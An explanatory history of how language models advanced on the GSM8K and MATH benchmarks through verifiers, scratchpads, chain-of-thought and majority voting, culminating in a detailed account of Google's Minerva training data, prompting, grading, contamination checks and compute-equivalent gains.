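*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. One problem is to find how many sodas are left from three 12-packs after three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. The correct answer is 36 − 22 = 14, but the dataset gives 11 because its solution mistakenly counts 3 extra sodas as drunk. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors.

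The OpenAI group fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on 7,500 of these problems and extrapolated how accuracy rose with size, much as Hendrycks and colleagues had done for MATH. The trend reached 80% accuracy at 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times the size of the largest GPT-3. The group added that on problems as hard as those in MATH, even moderate performance would take an impractically large number of parameters. This gave readers no reason to raise a MATH forecast, but the group was arguing for methods that depend less on size.

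Their own method used a second model, called a verifier, to choose among many attempts:

1. Fine-tune a model on the training problems for a short time.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and mark each one right or wrong by its final answer alone.
3. Train the verifier to predict these marks from the problem and the solution.
4. For each test problem, write 100 solutions and return the one that the verifier rates highest.

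A 6B model with a verifier slightly outscored a fine-tuned 175B model, so the verifier improved results about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Adding a verifier to the 175B model raised its score from about 35% to 55%. Verifiers didn't help when the training set was small, and the 6B model's accuracy fell when it generated more than 400 solutions per problem, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Another group had posted a similar method in September 2021, the contest's last month, so forecasters could have seen it.

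The paper found that writing out solutions, which had given GPT-2 trouble, helped a 6B model on GSM8K. The model solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps, but only 5.2% when it was fine-tuned to give just the answer.

### Why written steps began to help

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can do more computation for a hard answer than for an easy one only if it writes more tokens first. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) argued that this is partly why models fail at long calculations. They trained models to write intermediate results in what they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally the answer, 86.

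The group trained models to add numbers with up to eight digits and also tested them on nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer numbers, while larger models with a scratchpad did better than smaller ones. The scratchpad models had also seen more information in training, which might have explained the difference. To check, the group trained these models further to answer directly and found no significant benefit from the earlier scratchpad training. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from writing the steps during the test.

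Scratchpads also helped a 137B model given only four examples in its prompt. Its accuracy at evaluating polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1 rose from 8.8% to 20.1%.

On a harder task, predicting what a Python program will output, writing out each intermediate state in a scratchpad helped only after the model had more training data. Trained on 374 programming tasks, the model got 10.3% of the test tasks right by answering directly and 5.1% with the scratchpad. After the group added 17,000 more programs, the scratchpad score rose to 17.3% and the direct score fell to 5.1%. Five of the paper's authors later worked on Minerva.

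In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* showed that large models could work through problems in written steps without extra training. Wei and colleagues put eight solved problems in the prompt, with the steps written out. They first tested existing models, and a later revision added PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022. The table gives PaLM's scores on GSM8K. The last column is a rough estimate of how often each step must be right to produce the score with written steps, assuming every problem takes four equally hard steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong.

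| PaLM model | Answer only | Written steps | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% | 45% |
| 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% | 74% |
| 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | 87% |

On these assumptions, the 8B model would have needed 47% accuracy per step to match its answer-only score, and it fell just short. The 540B model would have needed 65% and was far above that. Per-step accuracy nearly doubled from the 8B model to the 540B model, while final accuracy rose from 4.1% to 56.9%.

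Written solutions had hurt the 1.5B GPT-2, most likely because its steps were unreliable. MATH problems need harder steps than GSM8K problems do, and often more of them. Model size matters mainly because it makes the steps more reliable, which training and tools can also do. A GPT-3 model with about 6.7B parameters and only a few-shot prompt scored lower on GSM8K with written steps (2.4%) than without them (4.0%). Cobbe and colleagues' 6B model, which gained so much from written steps, had trained on thousands of worked solutions and used a calculator.

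Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions by the 62B model to find out what a larger model does better. The 62B model misunderstood the problem in 20 of them, left out a step in 18, and made other errors in 7. The 540B model corrected a large part of each group. One problem asks how many 6-inch pieces Tracy gets from 4 feet of wire. The 62B model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540B model converted 4 feet to 48 inches and divided by 6 to get 8. Arithmetic errors were a smaller problem for the 540B model, since using a calculator raised its score only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

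The group also tested whether the steps help because of their content or only because writing more tokens gives the model more computation. They used LaMDA, an earlier Google model with 137B parameters, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K without steps and 14.3% with them. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before its answer and 6.1% when it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Extra tokens helped only when they contained useful intermediate results and came before the answer.

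*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out that neither scratchpads nor chain-of-thought keeps alternatives to the line of reasoning the model has started. If the first step is wrong, the model usually has no other line to switch to.

### Majority voting

Two months after the chain-of-thought paper, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed having the model solve each problem many times and comparing the answers. Their method, now usually called majority voting, has four steps:

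1. Give the model a few-shot prompt with written steps, followed by the new problem.
2. Have it write k separate solutions, drawing tokens at random so that the solutions differ.
3. Ignore the working and collect the final answers a₁, …, aₖ.
4. Return the answer a that occurs most often, which is the one with the largest value of Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a). Each term is 1 if solution i ended in a and 0 otherwise.

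In one example, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. PaLM's most probable solution ignored the last 15 miles and gave 40. Two of its randomly sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

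Voting can pick the right answer even when most solutions are wrong. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to the marble problem from MATH, which is 7, in 35% of its solutions. If the other 65% are spread over 13 wrong answers at 5% each, 40 solutions will contain about 14 sevens and about two of each wrong answer. Voting then picks 7 more than 99% of the time.

Majority voting can lower accuracy when many solutions make the same mistake. Suppose 35% of solutions give the correct answer, 7, while 45% treat the identical yellow marbles as different and give 15, and the remaining 20% are scattered. Forty solutions then contain about 14 sevens and 18 fifteens. The 7 wins the vote about 24% of the time (counting a tie as half a win), compared with a 35% chance that a single solution is correct. With 400 solutions, the 7 wins only about 1% of the time.

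A benchmark contains problems of both kinds. If half were like the first case and half like the second, one solution per problem would score 35%, and a vote over 40 solutions would score about 62%. A vote over 400 would score about 51%, because the shared mistake would win almost every time. Voting therefore raises a score if, on enough of the problems the model sometimes gets wrong, the right answer is the most common one, but it can't help with problems the model never solves.

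Wang and colleagues used 40 solutions per problem. Their models included UL2, another Google model, and Codex, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on computer code. These are the scores on GSM8K:

| Model | One solution | Vote over 40 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 | 0.61 |
| LaMDA 137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 | 0.62 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 | 0.81 |
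| Codex (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 17.9 | 0.86 |

The strongest models gained almost six times as many percentage points as the weakest. The gains look much more similar in log-odds, so a good part of the difference comes from each model's starting score.

PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens from web pages, books, news, source code and other general sources. With voting, PaLM came within six points of the 80% that Cobbe and colleagues had projected for a model about 18,000 times its size. It also beat their GPT-3 with a verifier by about 19 points. Some of that lead is due to PaLM being a better model, but voting also has the practical advantage of needing no second model and no training problems.

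Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each of PaLM's votes by the probability the model had given to that solution, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, about the same as the plain count, because PaLM gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. GPT-2 had shown the same weakness on MATH. Agreement among the solutions was a much better guide to whether an answer was right.

Variety among the solutions also mattered. When the group put the examples in LaMDA's prompt in 40 different orders and took the most probable solution each time, a vote over these solutions scored 19.2% instead of 27.7%. They suggest starting with 5 or 10 solutions, which give most of the gain with a fraction of the computation needed for 40.

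MATH was well suited to majority voting because its answers are short enough for a program to compare. The problems also aren't multiple choice, so wrong answers can vary widely. Lewkowycz and colleagues later used the method to get Minerva's score of 50.3%.

### Code and the calculator rule

One group did report a high score on MATH problems before Minerva. In *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems*, Drori, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had Codex write a Python program for each problem and used the program's output as the answer. A revision dated 1 June 2022 reports that Codex solved 81.1% of the MATH problems in their sample.

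The sample had 90 problems, 15 from each of six subjects, with geometry left out. Codex solved 65, or 72.2%, without any examples in its prompt. For each of the others, the group added a similar problem that Codex had already solved, along with its program. If the new program still gave a wrong answer, they added another example, up to about five. This brought the total to 73. The procedure uses the correct answer to decide when to stop, so Codex had several chances at those last eight problems, which an ordinary test doesn't allow.

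Lewkowycz and colleagues wrote that the small sample and changes to the wording of the questions made it difficult to compare the result directly with Minerva's. From sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. The group that tested Codex also excluded problems with images, and in its prompts it told Codex to write a program and sometimes specified which software library to use.

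A second result in the paper suggests that these choices made the test easier. Drori and colleagues also tried the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002, which answered in words. When given examples and told to think step by step, it solved 42.2% of the problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues measured 19.1% for OpenAI's davinci-002 on MATH. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in a sample of 90 problems. Drori and colleagues also give the earlier record as 8.8%, GPT-2's score in precalculus, instead of 6.9%.

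Codex's programs could also do mathematics that the model could not do by itself. One problem in the sample asks how many four-digit numbers whose digits add up to 9 are divisible by 11. A program can check all 9,000 four-digit numbers and find none. A person would use the rule that a number is divisible by 11 only if the sum of its first and third digits differs from the sum of its second and fourth by a multiple of 11. The two sums add up to 9, so their difference is less than 11 and would have to be 0. But two equal whole numbers can't add up to 9, so there are no such numbers.

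Commenters began arguing over the no-calculator rule in the forecasting questions after a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH in August 2023. One argued that such scores should count because nobody can stop AI systems from using these tools. Another saw no clear line between a program running beside a model and a calculator the model had learned to imitate internally, since both run on the same hardware.

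The commenter who defended the rule replied that exams draw this line all the time, by banning calculators but not mental arithmetic. They accepted calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams behind that benchmark allow them. The restriction makes sense for forecasting, since it keeps later scores comparable with the first ones. A score obtained with code instead measures how many of these problems AI can solve with ordinary software. Even if code were allowed, 81.1% on 90 selected problems was not a score on the benchmark and could not have settled the 2022 forecast.

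### Forecasts in the spring of 2022

The contest forecasts for June 2022 were final by then, and the two best-documented public predictions about MATH from that spring were both about later years. Metaculus' *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021), Barnett's question about the record at the start of 2025, opened on 13 December 2021. Users could revise their forecasts for three years as new papers came out, but the question did not cover June 2022. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) covered a series of dates, but it opened on 4 July 2022, four days after Google published Minerva.

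The other prediction was a bet that Barnett and Besiroglu offered in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) They were responding to a post that gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They thought this far too high and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one event on a list would happen by 1 January 2026. The list included a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator, a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, and a training run on hardware worth a billion dollars.

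The bet implies only a loose forecast for MATH. Barnett and Besiroglu must have put the chance of two or more events below 50%, but they would still have won if MATH had been the only one to happen. Including it on the list does show that they saw a score of 90% as a sign of unusually fast progress. Barnett later explained that this view relied heavily on what others, including the benchmark's creators, had said about its difficulty. Barnett didn't look through the dataset until after Minerva came out, and then decided that it was relatively easy.

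Barnett and Besiroglu's opponents weren't betting on mathematics in particular. One commenter who offered to take the 2026 bet thought the events involving MMLU and APPS, a programming benchmark, were the likely ones. The commenter called the two mathematical events plausible but knew much less about them. Barnett and Besiroglu made the bet with two people. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December.

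No known forecast from that spring combined the new methods into a higher estimate for MATH. A simple attempt would have used the gains on GSM8K, where written steps raised PaLM's log-odds by 1.80 and voting raised them by another 0.81. Adding both to the MATH record's log-odds of −2.60 gives 0.01, or a score of 50%.

That is almost exactly what Minerva scored, but the agreement is a coincidence. The calculation starts from a GPT-2 model that was fine-tuned on MATH, but PaLM was not. Even with written steps, PaLM scored only 8.8% on MATH. Adding the gain from voting to that gives about 18%, which is above the crowd's median of 12.7% but far below Minerva's 50.3%.

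## June 2022: how Minerva was trained, prompted and graded

Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers, cleaned to keep the formulas intact. It then tested the model by having it write out its steps in multiple attempts at each problem and taking the most common final answer, a method called majority voting.

### The training text

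Lewkowycz and colleagues used text from three sources.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages with formulas | 17.5B | 47.5% |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 21.0B | 47.5% |
| General text from PaLM's training set | over 100B | 5% |

The general text was the only part that PaLM had already been trained on. Developers often mix in some of the earlier training text so that a model doesn't lose its general language skills.

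arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Many of them write in LaTeX, a typesetting language that represents a formula as a string of ordinary characters. The fraction x²/4, for example, becomes `\frac{x^2}{4}`. A language model can learn to predict such strings just as it learns to predict English words.

The group started with the LaTeX files of 2 million papers, the latest from February 2021. They removed comments, everything before the first section heading, and everything from the appendix or bibliography onwards, then added the title and abstract. They dropped papers with no section headings, more than 75,000 tokens, or more than 0.6 tokens per character. This left 1.2 million papers, averaging about 17,500 tokens.

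### How the formulas survived

Web pages took more work because standard cleaning often removes the symbols and formatting that give a formula its meaning, as Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) explained in *Minerva*, Google's announcement of the model. Cleaning programs delete code and layout instructions to leave only readable sentences. This does little harm to prose, but a page that displays x²/4 uses layout instructions to raise the 2 and put the 4 below a line. Deleting those instructions turns the formula into "x24".

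Many web pages display formulas with MathJax, a program that runs in the reader's browser. The page's source contains each formula in LaTeX, usually between dollar signs. When the page loads, MathJax moves the LaTeX into a script tag, which normally holds program code, and labels the tag as mathematics. It then adds a second version of the formula for display. An ordinary cleaning program deletes the first version because it looks like code, and may reduce the second to something like "x24".

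Lewkowycz and colleagues kept the first version and deleted the second:

1. Take pages as of January 2022 whose code contains either a tag for mathematics or a label that MathJax attaches to the formulas it displays.
2. Copy the formulas out of the script tags. Some pages instead store the LaTeX as a note inside a mathematics tag, so copy those notes too.
3. Delete everything else inside the mathematics tags and the display elements, so that each formula appears only once.
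4. Remove most of the remaining layout instructions and keep only pages in English.

About 80% of the pages stored their formulas in one of the two places named in step 2. The others mostly used MathML, a tag-based format for formulas, which the group discarded. The result was 60 gigabytes of text from web pages, in addition to 58 gigabytes of papers.

This recipe was hard for outsiders to copy. For *OpenWebMath* (2023), Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues tried the same steps on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found very few of the script tags. The archive stores each page as it was before MathJax runs, with the formulas still between dollar signs. They suspect that Google had copies saved after MathJax had run. Without such copies, a program has to work out which dollar signs mark formulas, and most dollar signs on the web don't. In the sentence "the book costs $5 and the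 pen costs $2", a program with overly simple rules would take "5 and the pen costs" for mathematics. Paster and colleagues solved this with a longer set of rules and collected 14.7 billion tokens, nearly as many as Google had. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) reports that existing extraction tools still often miss equations or distort them.

Google released neither Minerva nor its training text, so OpenWebMath is also the best public guide to what the web pages in that text contained. Most of OpenWebMath's text comes from question-and-answer forums, and the Stack Exchange sites alone account for 18% of its documents. Google's collection probably had a similar mix. If so, much of it was the kind of text that had not helped in the Berkeley group's small 2021 experiment with Math StackExchange, though Google used about 20 times as much web text and far bigger models.

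### Training three sizes of PaLM

Google continued the pretraining of PaLM at three sizes.

| Model | Training steps | Tokens processed | Passes through the mathematical text | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 624,000 | 164B | 4.0 | 14 days |
| Minerva 62B | 416,000 | 109B | 2.7 | 17 days |
| Minerva 540B | 399,000 | 26B | 0.6 | 29 days |

The 8B model made about four passes over the collection of web pages and papers. These sources made up 95% of the training, so the model processed 0.95 × 164 = 155.8 billion tokens of them, and the collection held 38.5 billion. The same calculation for the 540B model gives 24.7 billion tokens, or about two thirds of the collection. Web pages and papers had equal shares of the training, but the collection held less web text, so the 540B model processed about 71% of the web text and 59% of the papers.

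The largest model was trained for almost as many steps as the 62B model, but each step covered 32 passages of 2,048 tokens rather than the 62B model's 128. Training it still took twice as long as training the 8B model, on eight times as much hardware. Lewkowycz and colleagues call it "highly undertrained" compared with the other two, so more training on the same text might well have raised its score.

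The 540B model's extra training used 26 billion tokens, about 3% of the 780 billion on which Google had originally trained PaLM.

### The prompt and the sampling settings

Every test problem came after the same four solved examples, whatever its subject. The group drew eight problems at random from the training part of MATH, left out any with drawing code, and settled on four that were short enough to leave room for the question. Besides the one about Terrell's weights, they are:

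- finding the values of x for which a quotient of two square roots is defined
- finding the determinant of a product of two matrices whose determinants are 2 and 12, which is 2 × 12 = 24
- finding a/b from the equations 6x − 4y = a and 6y − 9x = b, where multiplying the first by −3/2 gives −3a/2 = b and so a/b = −2/3

None of the four example problems is about geometry, counting or number theory. Each solution ends with "The final answer is", followed by the answer and "I hope it is correct."

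The prompt and question together could take up to 1,024 tokens. The program cut longer inputs from the beginning, which removed part of the first example but kept the whole question. The model could write up to 512 tokens in response, compared with the 20 that the Berkeley group had allowed GPT-3.

For the scores with one answer per problem, Minerva always chose the most probable token. For majority voting, it drew tokens at random, with two settings that made unlikely tokens rarer. The first, a temperature T of 0.6, replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become 61%, 26% and 13%. The second restricted each draw to the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, so that a very unlikely token could not spoil a long solution.

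The 8B and 62B models each generated 256 solutions per problem, or 1.28 million for the whole test. The 540B model generated only 64 per problem, presumably because each one took much more computation. This probably lowered its score only slightly, since the group found that voting among 64 solutions gave 97% of the accuracy it reached with large numbers of them.

### Grading

A program took the text between the two fixed phrases as the model's answer and standardized it. It removed formatting commands, words such as "dollars", "mph" and "meals", and commas in numbers such as 1,000. To write these rules, the group looked through correct answers from the benchmark and answers from Minerva and a rival model. They took particular care not to let wrong answers pass as right.

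The program then used SymPy, an algebra library, to compare the answer with the correct one. It subtracted one expression from the other, simplified the difference and accepted the answer if the result was zero, so 1/√3 and √3/3 counted as the same number. If the simplification took more than five seconds, the answer was marked wrong. SymPy only checked finished answers, so it did not break the rule against calculators.

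Grading with SymPy raised Minerva's scores by about one point. With voting, the 62B model scored 43.4% with SymPy and 42.2% without it. Lewkowycz and colleagues don't give this comparison for the 540B model, but the same gain would mean that its score of 50.3% would have been 49.1% without SymPy. Minerva may therefore have passed 50% only because of SymPy. Its margin above 50% is also smaller than the sampling error, which is about 1.4 points either way on 5,000 problems. Both effects are small compared with the gap between Minerva's score and the forecast of 12.7%.

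### The scores

| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Solutions per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B, the earlier record | 6.9% | | |
| OpenAI's davinci-002 | 19.1% | | |
| PaLM 8B | 1.5% | | |
| PaLM 62B | 4.4% | | |
| PaLM 540B | 8.8% | | |
| Minerva 8B | 14.1% | 25.4% | 256 |
| Minerva 62B | 27.6% | 43.4% | 256 |
| Minerva 540B | 33.6% | 50.3% | 64 |

All six Minerva scores are above the crowd's median forecast of 12.7%, including the smallest model's score with a single answer per problem.

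Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available model, under the same conditions as their own. Its score was high enough that anyone with access to it could have broken the record and beaten the forecast before Google did.

Minerva's mistakes were mostly errors of calculation or reasoning, and Dyer and Gur-Ari describe a sample of them as split about evenly between the two. One problem asks for n in the equation √400 = √81 + √n. The 8B model dropped all the square roots, solved 400 = 81 + n and answered 319. The correct solution is 20 = 9 + √n, so √n = 11 and n = 121. Another problem asks how many free throws Jenny made at her first basketball practice if she made 48 at the fifth and twice as many at each practice as at the one before. The 8B model halved 48 once and answered 24, but the number has to be halved four times, which gives 3. The 62B model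 solved both problems.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lewkowycz and colleagues read the 62B model's solutions to 100 random problems, 20 from each difficulty level, and estimated that 8% of its right answers came from incomplete or incorrect reasoning. They call these cases false positives.

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives among right answers | under 5% | 10% | under 5% | 15% | 30% |

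The figures match 0, 2, 0, 3 and 6 bad solutions in groups of 20. The average is only 8% because the model got more of the easy problems right, so the easy levels carry more weight. With such small groups, the figures for single levels are rough. Six out of 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 52%.

The group also checked the cases where luck was most likely. For 270 problems, only one of the 62B model's 256 solutions had the right answer, and the group read 25 of these right-answer solutions. Eleven were correct and four were correct but skipped steps. The other ten contained errors or depended on a diagram that the model hadn't really understood. One problem was to count the whole numbers from 25 to 250 that aren't perfect cubes. That range has 226 numbers, four of which are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. The model instead cubed 25 and 250, took rough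 logarithms to get 4 and 7, and calculated 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 cubes. It then subtracted 4 from 226 and got 222.

Ten out of 25 is 40%, though Lewkowycz and colleagues report roughly 30%. Both figures are far above 8%, so a right answer that appears only once in 256 attempts is much less trustworthy. Majority voting rarely returns such answers, which is one reason the group used it for their main results.

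The main weakness of the 8% figure is that it comes from a different model and method than the record score. The group did not inspect the 540B model's solutions or those behind answers chosen by vote. The 540B model with voting solved more problems, probably including more of the hard ones, where false positives are most common, but its reasoning was also generally better.

Voting can't be relied on to remove false positives. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check newer models' solutions to problems from MATH and two harder sets. Every model produced false positives, and choosing among many sampled solutions did not make them much rarer. Their standard was stricter in one respect, because they also counted solutions that left out essential steps. They used scoring models to help choose the answers,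 so they did not test plain majority voting as Minerva used it.

If 8% of the 540B model's right answers were false positives too, it solved about 46% of MATH with sound reasoning. That figure would fall to the forecast 12.7% only if three quarters of its right answers were false positives. In any case, the forecasting question was only about the accuracy of final answers.

### Whether the models had seen the problems before

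People discuss competition problems online, so the web pages in Minerva's training data might have included some of the test problems with their solutions. Outsiders couldn't examine the training text or the models, so the evidence comes from three checks by Lewkowycz and colleagues, all using the 62B model.

To check whether Minerva had memorised problems from its training text, the researchers took the 100 correctly answered problems on which the model's votes agreed most, because memorised problems should produce strong agreement. They compared each problem and its solution with passages from the training web pages using BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short runs of words two texts share. They then read the 250 highest-scoring passages. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems.

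The Minerva researchers concluded that these problems were not in the collection, although some MATH problems can be found on the web. The choice of problems makes this a better test than a random sample, but it covered only 2% of the benchmark. It also left out the arXiv papers and, more importantly, the web pages in PaLM's original training text.

A search for shared words can also miss a thoroughly reworded problem. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a later OpenAI paper, gives this as a reason its own removal of MATH problems from training text could not be complete. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that training Llama 2 models on reworded GSM8K test problems raised scores from 28.7% to as much as 95.3%. In a separate test on MMLU questions, a search for shared runs of ten words found neither the reworded nor the translated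 ones. The BLEU comparison is less strict than that search, and people read the closest matches, so it would probably have caught light rewording but not a translation.

To test whether the 62B model had memorised problems, the group chose 20 at random from those it had solved by majority vote, and changed either the wording or the numbers. In one version of Jenny's problem, free throws became three-pointers. In another, she made three times as many at each practice as at the one before, and 54 at the third, so the answer became 54 / 9 = 6. The model wrote 64 solutions to each version. If it had memorised the originals, it should have done worse on the altered problems, but there was no clear difference in either direction.

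Larger changes to the problems lowered accuracy somewhat. One replaced Jenny's problem with a story about Roger, who practises tennis ten times in a week and serves twice as many aces each time. Lewkowycz and colleagues don't treat this drop as clear evidence of memorisation, because such changes can also make a problem harder. Roger's problem is consistent with this explanation, since the number of practices is irrelevant to the answer.

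With only 20 problems, this check could find memorisation only if it was common. If the model had memorised one in ten of the problems it solved, a random 20 would include none of them about 12% of the time, and only one or two in most other cases. The check also couldn't detect whether the model had learned a standard method for a type of problem and applied it to new numbers. But human contestants also learn standard methods, and most people would count that as mathematical skill.

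The last check was to remove solutions that resembled the official ones. The group compared all 256 of the model's solutions to each test problem with the official solution. For 160 of the 5,000 problems, at least one correct solution had a BLEU score of 80 or more. These solutions tended to be short. One matched the official text exactly, but it was a single line dividing 6 by 4 to get 3/2, which many people would write the same way.

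The group then removed every solution whose similarity to the official one was above a set limit and counted the votes again. Accuracy held up even when they lowered the limit enough to remove loosely similar solutions. The model's score therefore didn't come from reciting the official solutions. In one problem, the task is to find the speed of a particle whose position at time t is (3 sin(t/4), 3 cos(t/4)). The official solution uses the fact that the particle goes round a circle of radius 3 in a time of 8π, so its speed is 6π/8π = 3/4. Minerva took the derivative of the position and calculated the derivative's length, which is also 3/4.

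This check would miss a model that had memorised only the final answer or a solution other than the official one. The second possibility is realistic because competition problems often have several published solutions.

None of these checks covered the 540B model, which set the record. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, but repetition also makes memorisation more likely. The 62B model was trained on the new text almost three times, while the 540B model was trained on only part of it, once.

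The 540B model also scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam from May 2022, which it can't have seen in training because Google had collected the web pages months earlier. The 62B model scored 57%, which was also the national average in 2021. The group left out three questions that relied on graphs and compared 2022 scores with the 2021 average, so the results are weak evidence of how Minerva compares with Polish students. They are better evidence against memorisation, although the exam is easier than MATH and its questions may resemble those of earlier years.

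The 540B model also added two ten-digit numbers correctly more than 80% of the time. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ such pairs, so it can't have memorised the answers to 500 random ones. It must have learned a procedure for adding that usually worked, though with 18-digit numbers it succeeded only a little over 20% of the time.

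## What Minerva's own comparisons say about each ingredient

Mathematical training raised the MATH score of Google's largest PaLM model from 8.8% to 33.6%, a gain of 24.8 percentage points. Majority voting added another 16.7 points, bringing the score to 50.3%. Before these two steps, PaLM was only 1.9 points above the old record of 6.9%, so they account for nearly all of the 43.4-point rise over that record. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested three model sizes in the same way, so the gain can be divided like this for each.

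### Training and voting at three sizes

| Size | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote | Gain from training | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% | 12.6 points (2.38 log-odds) | 11.3 points (0.73 log-odds) |
| 62B | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% | 23.2 points (2.11 log-odds) | 15.8 points (0.70 log-odds) |
| 540B | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% | 24.8 points (1.66 log-odds) | 16.7 points (0.69 log-odds) |

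A gain of 0.69 in log-odds doubles the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so voting roughly doubled that ratio at every model size. The larger models gained more percentage points mainly because their scores were closer to 50%.

Minerva's further training multiplied the odds of solving a problem by about 11 at 8B, 8 at 62B and 5 at 540B. The largest model appears to have gained the most when measured in percentage points, but it gained the least in log-odds. PaLM 8B solved only about 75 of the 5,000 problems, so its log-odds are uncertain by about 0.23 either way, which is too little to explain why the log-odds gain fell from 2.38 at 8B to 1.66 at 540B.

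There are two plausible reasons for the fall. A larger PaLM had already learned more mathematics from general text, so it had less to gain from the new text. The largest model also got much less of the new training, 26 billion tokens compared with 164 billion for the smallest. The paper includes no 540B model with the full amount of new training, so we can't tell from its scores how much each reason contributed. If the 540B model had gained as much in log-odds as the 8B model did, it would have scored about 51% with a single answer per problem.

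### What size contributed

With one answer per problem, Minerva 8B solved about 705 of the test problems and PaLM 540B solved about 440. Mathematical training therefore improved an 8B model's score more than making the model 63 times larger would have.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new method. They estimate that PaLM 540B took 67 times as much compute to train as PaLM 8B. Since Minerva 8B beat PaLM 540B, they put the gain from mathematical training at more than 67.

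This comparison leaves out the compute for Minerva's extra training. Google trained PaLM 8B on 780 billion tokens, then trained it on another 164 billion to make Minerva 8B. With both stages included, PaLM 540B still took about 52 times as much compute as Minerva 8B.

Davidson and colleagues also estimated exact gains by assuming that PaLM's accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. For MATH they got 1,700 for the training and 1,200,000 for training and voting together. They warn that some of their estimates of this kind look implausibly high. A rough version of the calculation, using the 8B scores, shows why:

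1. PaLM's score rose by 7.3 points over a 67-fold increase in compute, which is 1.83 tenfold increases, or 4.0 points for each.
2. Training put Minerva 8B 12.6 points ahead of PaLM 8B. That corresponds to 3.15 tenfold increases, or a factor of about 1,400.
3. With voting, the lead was 23.9 points. That corresponds to 5.98 tenfold increases, or a factor of about 950,000.

If PaLM's log-odds rise steadily instead, the same scores give factors of about 220 and 1,200. The second is about 800 times smaller than the corresponding straight-line estimate. Minerva 8B scored higher than any PaLM model, so both methods extrapolate beyond the scores they start from, as Hendrycks and colleagues did to get 10³⁵ parameters. The lower bound of 67 is more trustworthy because it only compares two measured scores.

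Even the lower bound depends on how good the larger model was. Davidson and colleagues point out that Google had trained PaLM 540B on too little text for its size. A model that made better use of the same compute would have scored higher and might have beaten Minerva 8B.

The bound also applies only to some kinds of problem. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, even Minerva 62B scored slightly below PaLM 540B, so the gain there was equivalent to less than about a ninefold increase in model size. The same was true of MMLU's science and mathematics questions. Minerva 8B beat PaLM 540B on OCWCourses, a set of 272 university-level science problems that the Minerva group had collected, but only by 7.7% to 7.1%, a difference of about two problems.

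The extra training took little computing compared with training PaLM from scratch. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it used about 10% as much chip time, counting both the number of chips and how long Google ran them. It used only about 3% as many tokens. The difference suggests that the extra training used its hardware less efficiently, perhaps because each step covered only 32 passages.

Larger Minerva models still scored higher. With one answer per problem, the 62B model scored 13.5 points above the 8B model, and the 540B model scored 6.0 points above the 62B model. The 6.0-point gain probably understates the benefit of size, since the 540B model was further trained on only about a quarter as many tokens as the 62B model.

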